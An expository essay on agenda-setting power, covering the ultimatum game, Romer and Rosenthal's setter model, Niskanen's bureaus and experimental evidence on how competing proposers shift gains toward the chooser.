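# Competition among several proposers as a check on the agenda-setter's advantage

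## How a single proposer gains from a take-it-or-leave-it draft

Agenda-setting power is influence over a decision that comes from controlling which proposals come up for approval. The simplest case has two parties, a proposer who writes a draft and a chooser who can accept or reject it but cannot write her own. If she rejects it, a fallback takes effect, often the status quo. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) gives three examples: Congress sends the president a bill to sign or veto, a prosecutor picks the charges on which a jury convicts or acquits, and an estate agent recommends a house on which the client may or may not make an offer. A person who may approve or refuse a plan drafted by an AI system is also in the chooser's position.

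Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied how much the proposer gains from a take-it-or-leave-it draft, and whether letting others write drafts too would reduce that gain. Two small games show what happens when the proposer has no rivals.

### Splitting ten units

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units, in whole units, between himself and the chooser. If she accepts, each gets the suggested share. If she refuses, both get nothing. The surplus, or total gain from agreement over the fallback, is 10.

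If the proposer and the chooser care only about their own units, she will accept any positive offer, because refusing leaves her with nothing. The proposer can foresee this, so he offers 1 and keeps 9. He may even keep all 10, since she gets 0 whether she accepts or refuses an offer of 0.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that every division of the pie is an equilibrium in this sense. For example, suppose a chooser has resolved to reject anything under 5, and the proposer offers 5. He would get nothing by offering less, and she can't do better by agreeing to low offers that he isn't making. Game theorists rule out the generous equilibria by adding a requirement, subgame perfection, that the chooser's plan must still make sense when she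 has to carry it out. A chooser who cares only about her own units would give up 4 units by refusing an offer of 4, so her resolution to refuse it isn't credible. Under this requirement she gets at most 1 unit.

In experiments, proposers offer more than theory predicts, and choosers often reject low offers. Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* describes the first experiment, published by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, in which players divided 4 or 10 German marks. Of 21 proposers, 7 offered an even split, and the average offer was 37 percent. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32 percent and choosers rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Across the later literature, Güth and Kocher report average offers of 40 to 50 percent, which choosers almost always accept, while acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. Given these rejections,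 a proposer who wants only money does best by offering between 40 and 50 percent, so some of the apparent generosity may be self-interest.

The even split is also less stable than the averages suggest. When Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles in the 1980s, so that players had paid for their positions, even splits nearly vanished and choosers got about a third. The 9-to-1 division is best read as an upper limit on what a sole proposer can take. Choosers who will give up money to punish a bad offer keep his share some way below that limit.

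### A point on a line

Most drafts concern how much to change something that both sides want changed, rather than how to divide a fixed sum. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this case using an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a budget to local voters in a yes-or-no vote.

Suppose policy is a point on a line. The fallback is 0, the chooser's ideal is 1, and she cares only about the outcome's distance from 1. She will then accept anything from 0 to 2, so a proposer whose ideal is 3 proposes 2. That outcome is as far from her ideal as the fallback is, so she is no better off than if nobody had written a draft. Because she is indifferent between the two, a cautious proposer would propose slightly less than 2.

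This is galling for her because both of them prefer a draft at 1 to the fallback at 0. The proposer would take 1 if those were his only options, but he never faces that choice because she can't propose a draft herself.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. They show that giving him a high ideal point instead matters only where he could have passed more than he wants. Later work mostly gives both the proposer and the chooser an ideal point. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) sets the fallback at 0 and the proposer's ideal at more than twice the chooser's. Policies up to twice the chooser's ideal then benefit both parties, and beyond that point their interests conflict. The factor of two can also hold when the chooser is uncertain about her ideal. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), she accepts a positive draft up to twice her *expected* ideal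 if her loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal, but this does not hold if her loss is proportional to that distance.

### The rent and the fallback

The agenda-setter rent is what a proposer gains, at the chooser's expense, from being the only one who can write the draft. The obvious benchmark for measuring it is the draft the chooser would have written herself. In the pie game, she would have taken all 10 units but gets 1, so the rent is 9 units. On the policy line, she would have chosen 1 but gets 2, so the rent is a one-unit shift in policy from her ideal towards the proposer's.

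Now make the fallback worse. Suppose that a rejected school budget means closing schools, so that the fallback sits at -1. That is two units from her ideal, and she will therefore accept anything up to 3. The proposer writes 3, gets exactly what he wants, and the rent has doubled. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

| Fallback | Drafts the chooser accepts | What a proposer with ideal 3 writes | Distance from her ideal of 1 |
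|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| -1 | -1 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
| -2 | -2 to 4 | 3 | 2 |

Once the fallback falls below -1, the rent stops growing because the proposer already gets his ideal policy. Less obviously, he also has power when the fallback lies on his side of her ideal, because he can withhold a draft. With the fallback at 2, she would accept any draft between 0 and 2, including her ideal, but he prefers 2 to all of them. He therefore proposes nothing, and policy stays one unit above her ideal.

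Likewise, in the pie game, if the chooser got 3 units instead of nothing by refusing, the proposer would have to offer 4 and could keep only 6.

Romer and Rosenthal drew some surprising conclusions from this. The worse an old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement a highway department can get voters to approve, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. Voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, because otherwise rejecting a proposal would leave them with no service at all. Zero-base budgeting, a reform that restarts every programme's budget from nothing, may raise spending on programmes that a majority would hate to lose.

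They also proposed a test using Oregon school boards, which needed a referendum to spend above a statutory amount. That amount, the fallback if the vote failed, was tied to each district's 1916 spending and grew at 6 percent a year. For many districts it was zero. If boards exploit the fallback, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more today, other things equal. Oregon later changed the rule, which created something closer to an experiment. From 1987 to 1990, a district where the vote failed could still spend at least as much as the previous year in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this guarantee sharply limited boards' ability to use the threat of a failed vote to get large budgets approved. The fallback therefore seems to affect actual spending, at least in school referendums.

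### When the proposer is unsure of the chooser

This assumes that the proposer knows what the chooser will accept. Often he doesn't, and she benefits from his uncertainty. Kartik and colleagues let the proposer offer a menu to a chooser whose ideal he doesn't know. Suppose the fallback is at 0 and his ideal is at 1. If her ideal is more likely to lie near 0 than near 1, his best menu is everything from 0 to 1, and she often picks her favourite. He offers her this much choice because the risk of a veto would otherwise be too high. But if her ideal is more likely to lie near his, and each unit of distance from his ideal is equally bad for him, he does best to offer only 1.

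If the proposer is free to return with another draft, a chooser whose ideal is private can sometimes hold out for a better one, but she can't count on it. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) finds equilibria in which a patient chooser gets roughly her ideal because the proposer keeps moderating his demands, and others in which he does as well as if he could bind himself in advance. He does this through a strategy called leapfrogging. Suppose his ideal is 1, the fallback is 0, and hers is either 0.4 or 0.6. The highest single draft that she accepts in both cases is 0.8. Instead, he opens with something just under 0.2. A chooser at 0.4 accepts, since the draft of 1 that would follow is worse for her than the fallback. A chooser at 0.6 refuses, because 1 is slightly nearer to her ideal than his opening draft. Her refusal reveals that her ideal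 is 0.6, so he has no reason to come down from 1, and she accepts it. On average, he does better this way than with 0.8 if he thinks it more than 75 percent likely that her ideal is 0.6.

A group of voters can do even worse than a single chooser. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study a setter who makes a series of proposals to forward-looking voters who decide by majority, adapting each proposal to what has already passed. If there are enough rounds, and policy has three or more dimensions or money can change hands, she almost always gets her favourite policy, wherever the process began. This can't happen to a single chooser with a veto, who never has to accept anything worse than the fallback.

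### Niskanen's bureaus

Concern about sole proposers came from the study of government agencies. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that an agency head wants the largest possible budget. He noticed that an agency offers the legislature a total output for a total budget, all or nothing, rather than selling by the unit as a firm does. A legislature that would rather pay than go without will pay up to the full value of the package, leaving consumers with none of the benefit.

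Niskanen's worked example shows how an agency making a take-it-or-leave-it offer differs from an ordinary monopoly. The first unit of a service is worth 200, each further unit is worth 1 less, and the average cost of Q units is 75 + 0.25Q. A competitive industry produces 100 units and leaves consumers with a surplus of 5,000. A private monopoly produces only 50 and leaves them 1,250. The agency produces about 167 units on a budget of 19,444, which just covers its costs, and leaves them nothing. The last unit costs about 158 to produce and is worth about 33. Most of what consumers lose therefore goes on output that isn't worth its cost, though auditors looking for waste would find none. The pie game leaves out this loss, because its proposer keeps everything the chooser loses.

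Niskanen proposed competition as one remedy. He wanted legislatures to encourage new bureaus, let existing ones produce each other's services, and shift work to whichever performed better, with antitrust-style rules to stop bureaus from dividing the field between them. He complained that reformers who wanted to merge overlapping agencies were doing the opposite. He developed these ideas into a full theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (Niskanen, 1971), where he again argued for competing bureaus and private suppliers.

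Critics objected to the all-or-nothing offer. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argues that the result holds only for a bureau that can practise perfect price discrimination, charging its sponsor the full value of every unit. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, find it strange that the legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay and then lets the bureau choose. In their own model, the legislature bargains with the bureau through committees that decide the budget, and competition among bureaus does not necessarily improve matters. I think this is a good objection to Niskanen's account of legislatures but a weak one to the underlying logic, which requires only a party that can do little more than say yes or no.

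### Two candidates instead of one setter

Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, names Niskanen's book as the motivation for the model he built with Romer. They contrasted their sole proposer with the standard account of elections, in which two candidates compete for the median voter, who has as many people wanting more spending than she does as wanting less. Suppose the median voter has the same preferences as the chooser in the line game. If one candidate promises 2, the other wins by promising 1.5, and the first can then win with 1.2. The Nash equilibrium is for both to promise 1, because neither can then gain by moving. The fallback has no effect, since one of the candidates takes office whatever happens. Romer and Rosenthal therefore thought they could use Oregon to distinguish the two accounts, because under competition a change in the fallback should not change the outcome.

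The market version of this is Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same good undercut one another until no profit is left. Two sellers are enough, as when two shops stock an identical kettle that costs each of them 20. If one charges 30, the other can take every customer by charging 29, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches 20. Classroom evidence on markets in general is consistent with this. In *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) ran standardised experiments with thousands of students and found that two-person bargaining tends towards equal shares, while markets quickly reach the price that matches supply and demand.

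Competition among proposers has a drawback that doesn't appear in the line game. Romer and Rosenthal show that when there are several voters and some of them like the fallback, majorities can cycle, with each proposal losing to another, whereas a sole setter always produces a decision. This cycling doesn't occur with a single chooser who has consistent preferences.

The bigger difficulty is that rival proposers may all want the same thing. The candidates and the shopkeepers care only about being picked, so competition among them can give the chooser the whole surplus. But a second school superintendent may want a large budget just as much as the first, and a bias that all the proposers share could persist however many there are. Romer and Rosenthal ended their article by asking whether competition for the setter's position would bring the outcome to the median voter's ideal or leave some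 of the monopoly power in place.

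## Rivals who want to be chosen

A private prize is a benefit that goes only to the proposer whose draft the chooser accepts, such as a fee, a contract or an office. Proposers who care only about the prize are the most useful rivals for a chooser. In theory, two of them give her almost the whole surplus. In laboratory experiments, she gets much more with two proposers than with one, but she usually needs three or four to get nearly all of it.

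### How the bidding works

In this version of the ultimatum game, a second proposer competes to divide the pie of 10 units. Each proposer writes a draft in whole units without seeing the other's. The chooser may accept one draft or refuse both. The proposer whose draft she accepts keeps whatever he hasn't offered her, and his rival gets nothing. If the offers are equal, she tosses a coin.

A chooser who cares only about her own units takes the higher offer, as long as it is more than nothing. Now suppose that both proposers offer 1, as a sole proposer would. Each has an even chance of keeping 9, which is worth 4.5 on average. But a proposer who offers 2 instead wins for certain and keeps 8. The same temptation exists at most other pairs of equal offers:

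| Both offer | Average gain from staying there | Gain from offering one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 |

A proposer gains by raising its offer until both offer 8, where a raise makes no difference. If both offer 9, a raise would mean giving away the whole pie. If both offer 10, neither gains by lowering its offer, because the chooser would take the other one.

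Unequal offers can't be an equilibrium. The lower bidder gets nothing, so he would rather match his rival and have an even chance of keeping something. If the rival offers all 10, matching him gains nothing, but the rival could then lower his offer a little and keep something. There are three equilibria, in which both bidders offer 8, 9 or 10. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) point out in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* that with a pie of 100 units, the equilibrium offers are 98, 99 and 100. The chooser then gets at least 98 percent of the pie, and finer units bring her share closer to the whole.

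With nine proposers, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to offer 8. Each would have one chance in nine of keeping 2 units, which is worth about 0.2, whereas offering 9 would bring in 1 unit for certain. If all nine offer 9, each expects a ninth of a unit and would get nothing by raising or lowering the offer, so this is one equilibrium. In the others, at least two proposers offer the full 10, and the rest can offer anything because they can't win a prize. If only one proposer offered 10, that proposer would do better to lower the offer. In theory, going from two proposers to nine therefore gains the chooser at most one or two units, while going from one to two gains at least seven.

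A second proposer makes the chooser's refusals credible, which she couldn't do on her own. If someone else has offered her 5, she can refuse a 4 and lose nothing.

Competition also makes the chooser's fallback irrelevant, as it does when two candidates compete in an election. Two rivals would offer her 8 units or more whether refusing every offer left her with 3 units or none. A chooser with a terrible fallback therefore has the most to gain from a second proposer.

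### What the argument assumes

The bidding argument needs five conditions, and each can easily fail:

- The chooser sees every offer. If only one draft reaches her, its author is in effect a sole proposer, however many others wrote one.
- Drafts cost nothing to write. Two proposers who both offer 8 expect to make 1 unit each. If a draft cost 2 units to write, both would lose money, so at least one would do better to stay away.
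- The game is played once. If the same two proposers meet every week, they may both learn to offer 1, which earns them 4.5 units a week each instead of 1 or less.
- Losers get nothing.
- Any proposer can deliver what he offers, at the same cost as his rivals.

To see how much the fourth condition matters, suppose that the losing proposer receives 3 units from elsewhere whenever the chooser accepts a draft. If both offer 5, each expects 4, the average of 5 for winning and 3 for losing. Offering 6 would also earn 4, so neither gains by raising his offer. Neither wants to win with an offer above 7, because the winner would then keep less than the loser receives. The equilibrium offers fall from between 8 and 10 to between 5 and 7, so the chooser loses 3 of the 10 units.

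The fifth condition fails when the winner can't cheaply supply everyone he has won. A shop that undercuts its rival gets all the customers, but if each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, serving them all may lose money, so undercutting stops early. *24*, an experimental study of price competition among two, three and four firms with rising costs, notes that such markets have a wide range of equilibrium prices. With more than two firms, the most common price was 24. Average prices were lower when there were more firms, because the firms colluded less.

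Economists call the basic result the Bertrand paradox because profits rarely fall to zero in real markets with two sellers. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Price competition and market concentration*, review the usual explanations, including rising costs, limited capacity, goods that differ, repeated dealings and private information about costs or demand. Each explanation is a way that real markets differ from the model. An experiment can remove all of these differences and test whether people then bid as the theory predicts.

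### Nine proposers in four cities

In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared the two-person ultimatum game with a market in each of the four cities. In the market, nine proposers made offers to one chooser, who was allowed to accept only the highest.

The markets converged to the equilibrium in all four countries, and no differences between countries affected what people earned. In two-person bargaining, outcomes differed from the theoretical prediction in every country, many pairs failed to agree, and results varied from country to country. If bad translations or different currencies had caused that variation, they should have disturbed the markets too.

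The chooser got nearly everything in these markets, an outcome as lopsided as the 9-to-1 split in the proposer's favor that choosers often refuse. Other experiments have produced results just as unequal. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) notes that competitive laboratory markets usually reach equilibrium within a few rounds, even where buyers or sellers take the entire gain.

Nine proposers is a large number, though, and the chooser had to take the highest offer, so she could not favour anyone for another reason. The results show that strong competition works, but not how much a single rival achieves, or why people who care about fairness in one game appear to ignore it in the other.

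### Why people who dislike unfair splits bid everything away

One explanation is that most people are selfish and the ultimatum game merely confuses them. Fischbacher and colleagues prefer a model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, in which many people dislike inequality but competition leaves them unable to do anything about it. In a game with n players, the utility of player i is

$$u_i=\pi_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(\pi_i-\pi_j,0)$$

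π is a player's money, α measures how much she minds having less than others, and β measures how much she minds having more. The model assumes β is no larger than α, so that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead. It also assumes β is below 1, so that nobody would throw away money to reduce her lead.

In an ultimatum game over 100 units, the proposer offers the chooser s, which is less than half. If she accepts, she has s and he has 100 − s, so her utility is s − α(100 − 2s). If she refuses, both have nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses anything below 100α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is about 33 when α is 1 and about 44 when α is 4. A selfish chooser, whose α is 0, accepts any offer.

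Some proposers will also offer half without any threat of refusal. Each unit a proposer gives away narrows his lead by 2 units, so he loses 1 unit but gains 2β from the smaller gap. If his β is above 0.5, he keeps giving until the shares are equal.

A proposer with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 would offer an even split if he had no rivals. Suppose he has one rival, who offers the chooser 60. If he lets this offer win, he gets 0 while the other two have 100 between them, so his utility is −50. If he offers 61 and wins, he keeps 39. Being 22 behind the chooser lowers his utility by 11, and being 39 ahead of his rival lowers it by another 11.7. His utility is then 16.3, so he outbids the rival.

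The same holds at every offer from 50 upwards. Winning with an offer of s is better than losing by

(100 − s)(1 + α − β/2)

which is positive whenever s is below 100. An aversion to being behind, α, makes winning *more* attractive. The factor in the second bracket is the same at every such offer, so it drops out when a proposer compares staying level with raising his offer by one. He reaches the same answer as a selfish proposer would, and the equilibrium offers are still 98, 99 and 100.

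He would have preferred an even split, but he can't bring one about alone. If he offers 50, a rival can offer 51 and share the pie with the chooser instead. The chooser could help by turning down the higher offer, but she would do so only if she very strongly disliked being ahead, with a β above two-thirds. Fischbacher and colleagues think such people are rare. A sole proposer with a β that high would insist on an even split even if more than half of every unit he gave away were lost before it reached the chooser.

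This argument holds only if accepting the draft settles everything. In gift-exchange experiments, employers offer a wage, and workers who accept it then decide how hard to work. Competition among workers has little effect on wages there, because a badly paid worker can respond by doing less. Proposers in a bidding game lack this way of enforcing fairness, because they can't act after the deal.

### Adding one rival

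Fischbacher and colleagues tested the effect of a small amount of competition by running the ultimatum game and then adding a second proposer, leaving the other rules unchanged. The experiment, which also had versions with several choosers, involved 238 students in Zurich in 1999 and 2000. They divided 100 units in each of 20 periods, with anonymous partners drawn at random each time. The 100 units were worth 2.40 Swiss francs in the ordinary game and 3.60 with two proposers, which kept the amount per player the same. Students also received 10 francs for showing up.

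The average accepted offer was 42.7 with one proposer and 70.3 with two. The gap widened with practice, and in the last period the averages were 41.1 and 77.8. The experimenters drew partners from within separate groups of students, so each group provides an independent result. The four groups with two proposers averaged 71.5, 73.0, 76.7 and 89.8 in the last period.

Competition from one rival nearly doubled the chooser's share, but it was still about 20 units short of the predicted 98. More practice might have narrowed the gap, although average offers had largely levelled off over the last eight to ten periods.

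Proposers had little reason to go higher. Offers of 65 and 70 earned the most on average, and in the last ten periods 61 percent of offers were between 60 and 80. An offer above 90 always won, but it left the winner with almost nothing. A proposer who followed the theory and offered 98 would have earned less than the other proposers.

The authors attribute this to mistakes and to people's expectations of mistakes. They add a standard model of decision errors, quantal response equilibrium, to Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. In this model, people usually choose the best action but sometimes choose another, and the less a mistake costs, the more often they make it. A chooser occasionally takes the worse draft. More importantly, each proposer knows that his rival may well offer much less than 98, so he can offer less too. His rival can reason the same way, so small errors grow into a large departure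 from the equilibrium.

The authors fitted only one parameter of this combined model to their data, the size of the errors. They took the preferences unchanged from Fehr and Schmidt, who assume that 30 percent of people are selfish and the rest dislike inequality to varying degrees. The combined model was the only one they tried that matched the spread of offers with two proposers. Inequality aversion alone predicts that every offer will be 98 or above, and errors alone predict too wide a spread. The combined model's good fit in the ordinary ultimatum game is less impressive, because Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their figures to match earlier ultimatum experiments.

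### Two, three or four

Dufwenberg and Gneezy varied the number of rivals directly. In their game, each player names a price from 2 to 100. The player with the lowest price earns that many points, and the others earn nothing. Players who tie for the lowest price split the points. A price of 30 is equivalent to an offer of 70 to a buyer who would pay up to 100, though the game has no human chooser. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 2, whether there are two players or four.

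Twelve students took part in each session. In each of ten rounds, the students wrote down their prices, and the experimenters then matched them at random into groups of two, three or four and posted all the prices on a blackboard. A hundred points were worth 5 Dutch guilders, or about 3 US dollars at the time, on top of 7.50 guilders for showing up. The experimenters ran two sessions for each group size. In two further sessions, they matched pairs from a pool of 24 students, which made it harder to build a reputation.

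In the first round, prices were similar across group sizes. By round ten, the average winning price in groups of three had fallen to 5.3 in one session and 3.2 in the other. In groups of four, it fell to 2 and 2.4. In pairs, it dropped for several rounds and then rose, ending at 37.8 and 36. One student in a session with pairs named a price of 2 in every round, but the others didn't follow.

Combining the two experiments gives a rough picture of how the chooser's share depends on the number of proposers, with prices converted into offers out of 100:

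| Proposers | Experiment | Chooser's share in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fischbacher and colleagues | 41 |
| 2 | Fischbacher and colleagues | 78 |
| 2 | Dufwenberg and Gneezy, pool of 12 | 63 |
| 2 | Dufwenberg and Gneezy, pool of 24 | 78 |
| 3 | Dufwenberg and Gneezy | 96 |
| 4 | Dufwenberg and Gneezy | 98 |

The comparison is loose because only Fischbacher and colleagues had a person choose between the offers. In both experiments, though, a substantial part of the pie did not go to the chooser when there were two proposers.

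Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest a simple reason why a third competitor matters so much. Suppose each rival has a 5 percent chance of carelessly naming 100 and otherwise names 2. With one rival, a player who names 99 wins only if that rival is careless, so he earns 4.95 points on average. Naming 2 earns him about 1.05, so he does better by gambling on the rival's mistake. With two rivals, he needs both to be careless, which has a 1 in 400 chance. Naming 99 is then worth about 0.25 points and naming 2 about 0.70, so he does better by naming 2. Dufwenberg and Gneezy offer this as an illustration rather than a full account of their data. Like the explanation from Zurich, it relies on the idea that a proposer bids less hard when he doubts that a rival will bid hard.

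A larger group also helps the chooser even if nobody bids differently, because she needs only one good draft and the best of four is likely to be better than the best of two. This matters because many individual prices never came near the equilibrium. In the last round, the average price in groups of three and four was still between 12 and 21, far above the average *winning* price. Some students had given up on earning anything by undercutting and named very high prices, which didn't hurt buyers as long as someone else in the group named a low one.

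The pairs may have been cooperating, though random matching makes that difficult, since a student who names a high price in one round will probably face someone else in the next. Some students seem to have tried anyway. In one session with groups of four, six of the twelve students named 100 in round five, and one of them had done so from the start, apparently as a signal to the others. The average winning price rose from 6.3 in the first round to 28 in the sixth before collapsing. Prices in pairs also drifted upwards in the later rounds, but didn't collapse. Prices with the larger pool were somewhat lower but also rose towards the end, so reputation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

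Other experiments have also found the difference between two and three competitors seen in these sessions. In 1963, Fouraker and Siegel found much the same pattern when the same two or three people played each other repeatedly. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later price-setting experiments, by Orzen, by Davis, and by Fonseca and Normann, in which markets with two sellers were also less competitive and more profitable. It reports similar results for experiments where firms choose quantities instead of prices. A 2018 meta-analysis by Horstmann and colleagues found more tacit collusion (restraint without communication) with two firms than with three or four.

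I would therefore treat "two are enough" as a claim about perfectly reliable bidders. With human bidders, going from one proposer to two gives the chooser the largest gain, often 20 to 40 percent of the pie, and adding a third gives her most of what is left. The evidence for the third proposer's effect is limited, since Dufwenberg and Gneezy ran only two sessions for each group size and the stakes were small, but the direction of the effect is the same across experiments with quite different rules.

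### When choosers compete too

So far, there has been only one chooser. If several choosers want the same draft and only one can have it, competition also works against them.

Fischbacher and colleagues tested this with a single proposer who made one offer to two or five choosers. If more than one accepted, a random draw decided who got the money. The average accepted offer was 42.7 with one chooser, 25.5 with two and 16.2 with five. By the last period, the averages with two and five choosers had fallen to 18.8 and 13.8.

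Selfish choosers would have accepted almost any offer even without rivals, so the standard theory predicts no change. Inequality aversion explains the drop. A lone chooser who refuses 20 leaves the proposer with nothing. When another chooser will probably accept, refusing only removes her own chance of being chosen. The students' stated beliefs support this explanation. Those who expected every other chooser to refuse were about 37 percentage points more likely to refuse as well. Once the authors accounted for beliefs, the number of choosers made little difference.

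When proposers and choosers both face competition, the outcome depends on how many there are of each. In *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) analyse a game in which every proposer has his own pie and can share it with only one chooser. The choosers see all the offers and pick a proposer at the same time, without consulting each other. If several pick the same proposer, he shares his pie with one of them, chosen at random, and the rest get nothing.

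Suppose there are two choosers and two proposers, one offering 50 percent of the pie and the other 60. If both choosers pursue the 60, each has an even chance of getting it, for an expected share of 30 percent. A chooser who expects the other to pursue the 60 would therefore do better to take the 50. In equilibrium, each chooser picks the lower offer about 36 percent of the time. As a result, the proposer who offers 50 has about a 60 percent chance of finding a partner, whereas with a single chooser he would have none.

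This weakens the pressure to bid higher. If both proposers offer 50 percent of a pie, each finds a partner three times out of four and so expects to earn 37.5 percent. If one raises his offer to 60, his chance of finding a partner rises to about 87 percent, but he keeps only 40 and so expects less than 35. Lowering his offer to 40 also leaves him worse off. Both therefore offer half, even though they are in full competition and nobody in the model cares about fairness.

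For K proposers and L choosers, with at least two of each, the equilibrium offer as a share of the pie is

$$s^*=\frac{L(K-1)^L}{K^{L+1}-(K-1)^{L-1}\left((K-1)K+L\right)}$$

The formula gives these offers, in percent:

| | 2 choosers | 3 choosers | 4 choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 proposers | 50 | 27 | 15 |
| 3 proposers | 73 | 53 | 39 |
| 4 proposers | 82 | 67 | 55 |

One extra chooser sharply reduces what proposers offer. Two proposers offer a lone chooser the whole pie, but they offer half when there are two choosers and about a quarter when there are three. When there are many proposers and equally many choosers, the offer settles at about 58 percent. A chooser expects only 37 percent of a pie on average, because choosers who pick the same proposer can end up with nothing. These are theoretical results, checked with computer simulations of evolving populations rather than with human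 players.

Choosers are better off with some risk of picking the same proposer, because a proposer with a poor offer then risks being left alone. If two choosers agreed in advance to pick different proposers, no pie would go to waste, but each of the two proposers would be certain of a partner whatever he offered, so he would offer nothing.

Having more choosers does this damage only because each proposer can serve just one of them. Krakovská and colleagues note that if a proposer can accept everyone who picks him, the choosers no longer compete with each other. All of them can take the best offer, and the proposers go back to offering the whole pie. Tenants compete for a flat, which benefits the landlord, but customers who buy the same software don't take it away from each other, so a second supplier can help all of them.

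## Rivals who care about the outcome

Some proposers have an outcome preference, meaning that they care which policy takes effect but not who wrote it. A conservation group that drafts a low fishing quota, for example, is just as happy if the minister signs another group's equally low quota. Bidders for a private prize, by contrast, compete because the loser gets nothing. A second proposer with an outcome preference may give the chooser everything she wants or nothing at all, depending mainly on which way he is biased.

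Political scientists first studied these proposers as candidates for office. The usual theory, which Downs set out in 1957, assumes that candidates care only about winning. Wittman's *Candidate Motivation* (1983) assumes that they care about policy as well, and reports that the results of then-recent studies fit this version but not the original. Calvert (1985) examined how much of the usual theory still holds when candidates have policy preferences and can't be sure how people will vote.

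The line game can cover these proposers with small changes. The fallback is still 0 and the chooser's ideal is still 1, so she accepts any draft from 0 to 2. Two proposers now write drafts at the same time. She takes the draft nearer to 1, and tosses a coin if they are equally near. Each proposer wants the outcome as close as possible to his own ideal. A sole proposer with an ideal of 3 would write 2.

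### Ideals on opposite sides

Suppose one proposer's ideal is 3 and the other's is -1. On his own, the low proposer would propose nothing, because he prefers the fallback of 0 to any other outcome she would accept. The high proposer on his own would propose 2. Either outcome is one unit from her ideal.

Together they give her exactly what she wants. If the high proposer writes 2, the low proposer can no longer keep policy at 0 by writing nothing, but he can win with 0.1, which is nearer to 1. The high proposer would then do better with 1.8, the low proposer with 0.3, and so on. As long as the winning draft is on one side of 1, the proposer on the other side can gain by writing something slightly nearer. When both write 1, neither can change the outcome, because she would take the rival's draft instead. This is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

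This situation, in which the chooser's ideal lies between the rivals' ideals, is called bracketing. The outcome doesn't depend on how extreme the rivals are. Ideals of -50 and 3 also lead to 1, since a proposer at -50 is just as keen to stop the outcome from rising above 1.

Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, proves the same result for elections, with the median voter in the chooser's place, and credits it to Wittman, Calvert and Roemer. The important step is ruling out ties between candidates at different positions. Two candidates at 0.5 and 1.5 each have an even chance of winning, but either can win for certain by moving slightly closer to 1. He gives up almost nothing on policy and removes the risk of getting his opponent's policy.

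The result depends on the winner having to carry out what he wrote. *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan 2004) describes "citizen candidate" models, in which politicians can't bind themselves to their promises, so voters expect the winner to pursue his own ideal. A chooser facing rivals at -1 and 3 would then expect one of those two policies. Both are further from her ideal than the fallback, so she would refuse both proposers. A draft that takes effect exactly as written avoids this problem, but one that leaves its author to fill in the details may not.

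### Ideals on the same side

If the low proposer's ideal moves up to 1.4, both rivals want more than the chooser does. The low proposer can then propose his own ideal. To beat it, the high proposer would have to propose a policy between 0.6 and 1.4, but any such policy is further from his ideal of 3 than 1.4 is, so he lets 1.4 win. The chooser gets the ideal of the less biased rival, which is 0.6 units better for her than the 2 she would have got from the high proposer alone.

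This outcome holds even if the proposer isn't bound by his draft, because he has written what he wants. In that respect, a moderately biased rival is more reliable than an extreme one from the other side.

There are other Nash equilibria, however. If both proposers propose 1.2, neither can raise the outcome alone, because she would choose the other's 1.2. Osborne shows that in an election, every common position from the median voter's ideal to the nearer candidate's ideal is an equilibrium. Here, that range is 1 to 1.4.

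The outcomes below 1.4 require the high proposer to write a low draft for no good reason. Game theorists often exclude such behaviour by removing weakly dominated choices. A draft is weakly dominated if its author has another that never does worse for him, whatever the rival writes, and sometimes does better. Removing these drafts takes two rounds:

1. The chooser finds 0.8 and 1.2 equally good, but both proposers prefer 1.2. The same is true of every draft below 1 and its mirror image above 1, so the drafts below 1 go. So do those above 2, which she would never accept.
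2. When both proposers write between 1 and 2, the lower draft always wins. A proposer can therefore pull the outcome down but can't push it up. The high proposer never wants it lower, so he writes 2. The other wants it no lower than 1.4, so he writes 1.4.

Only the outcome of 1.4 remains.

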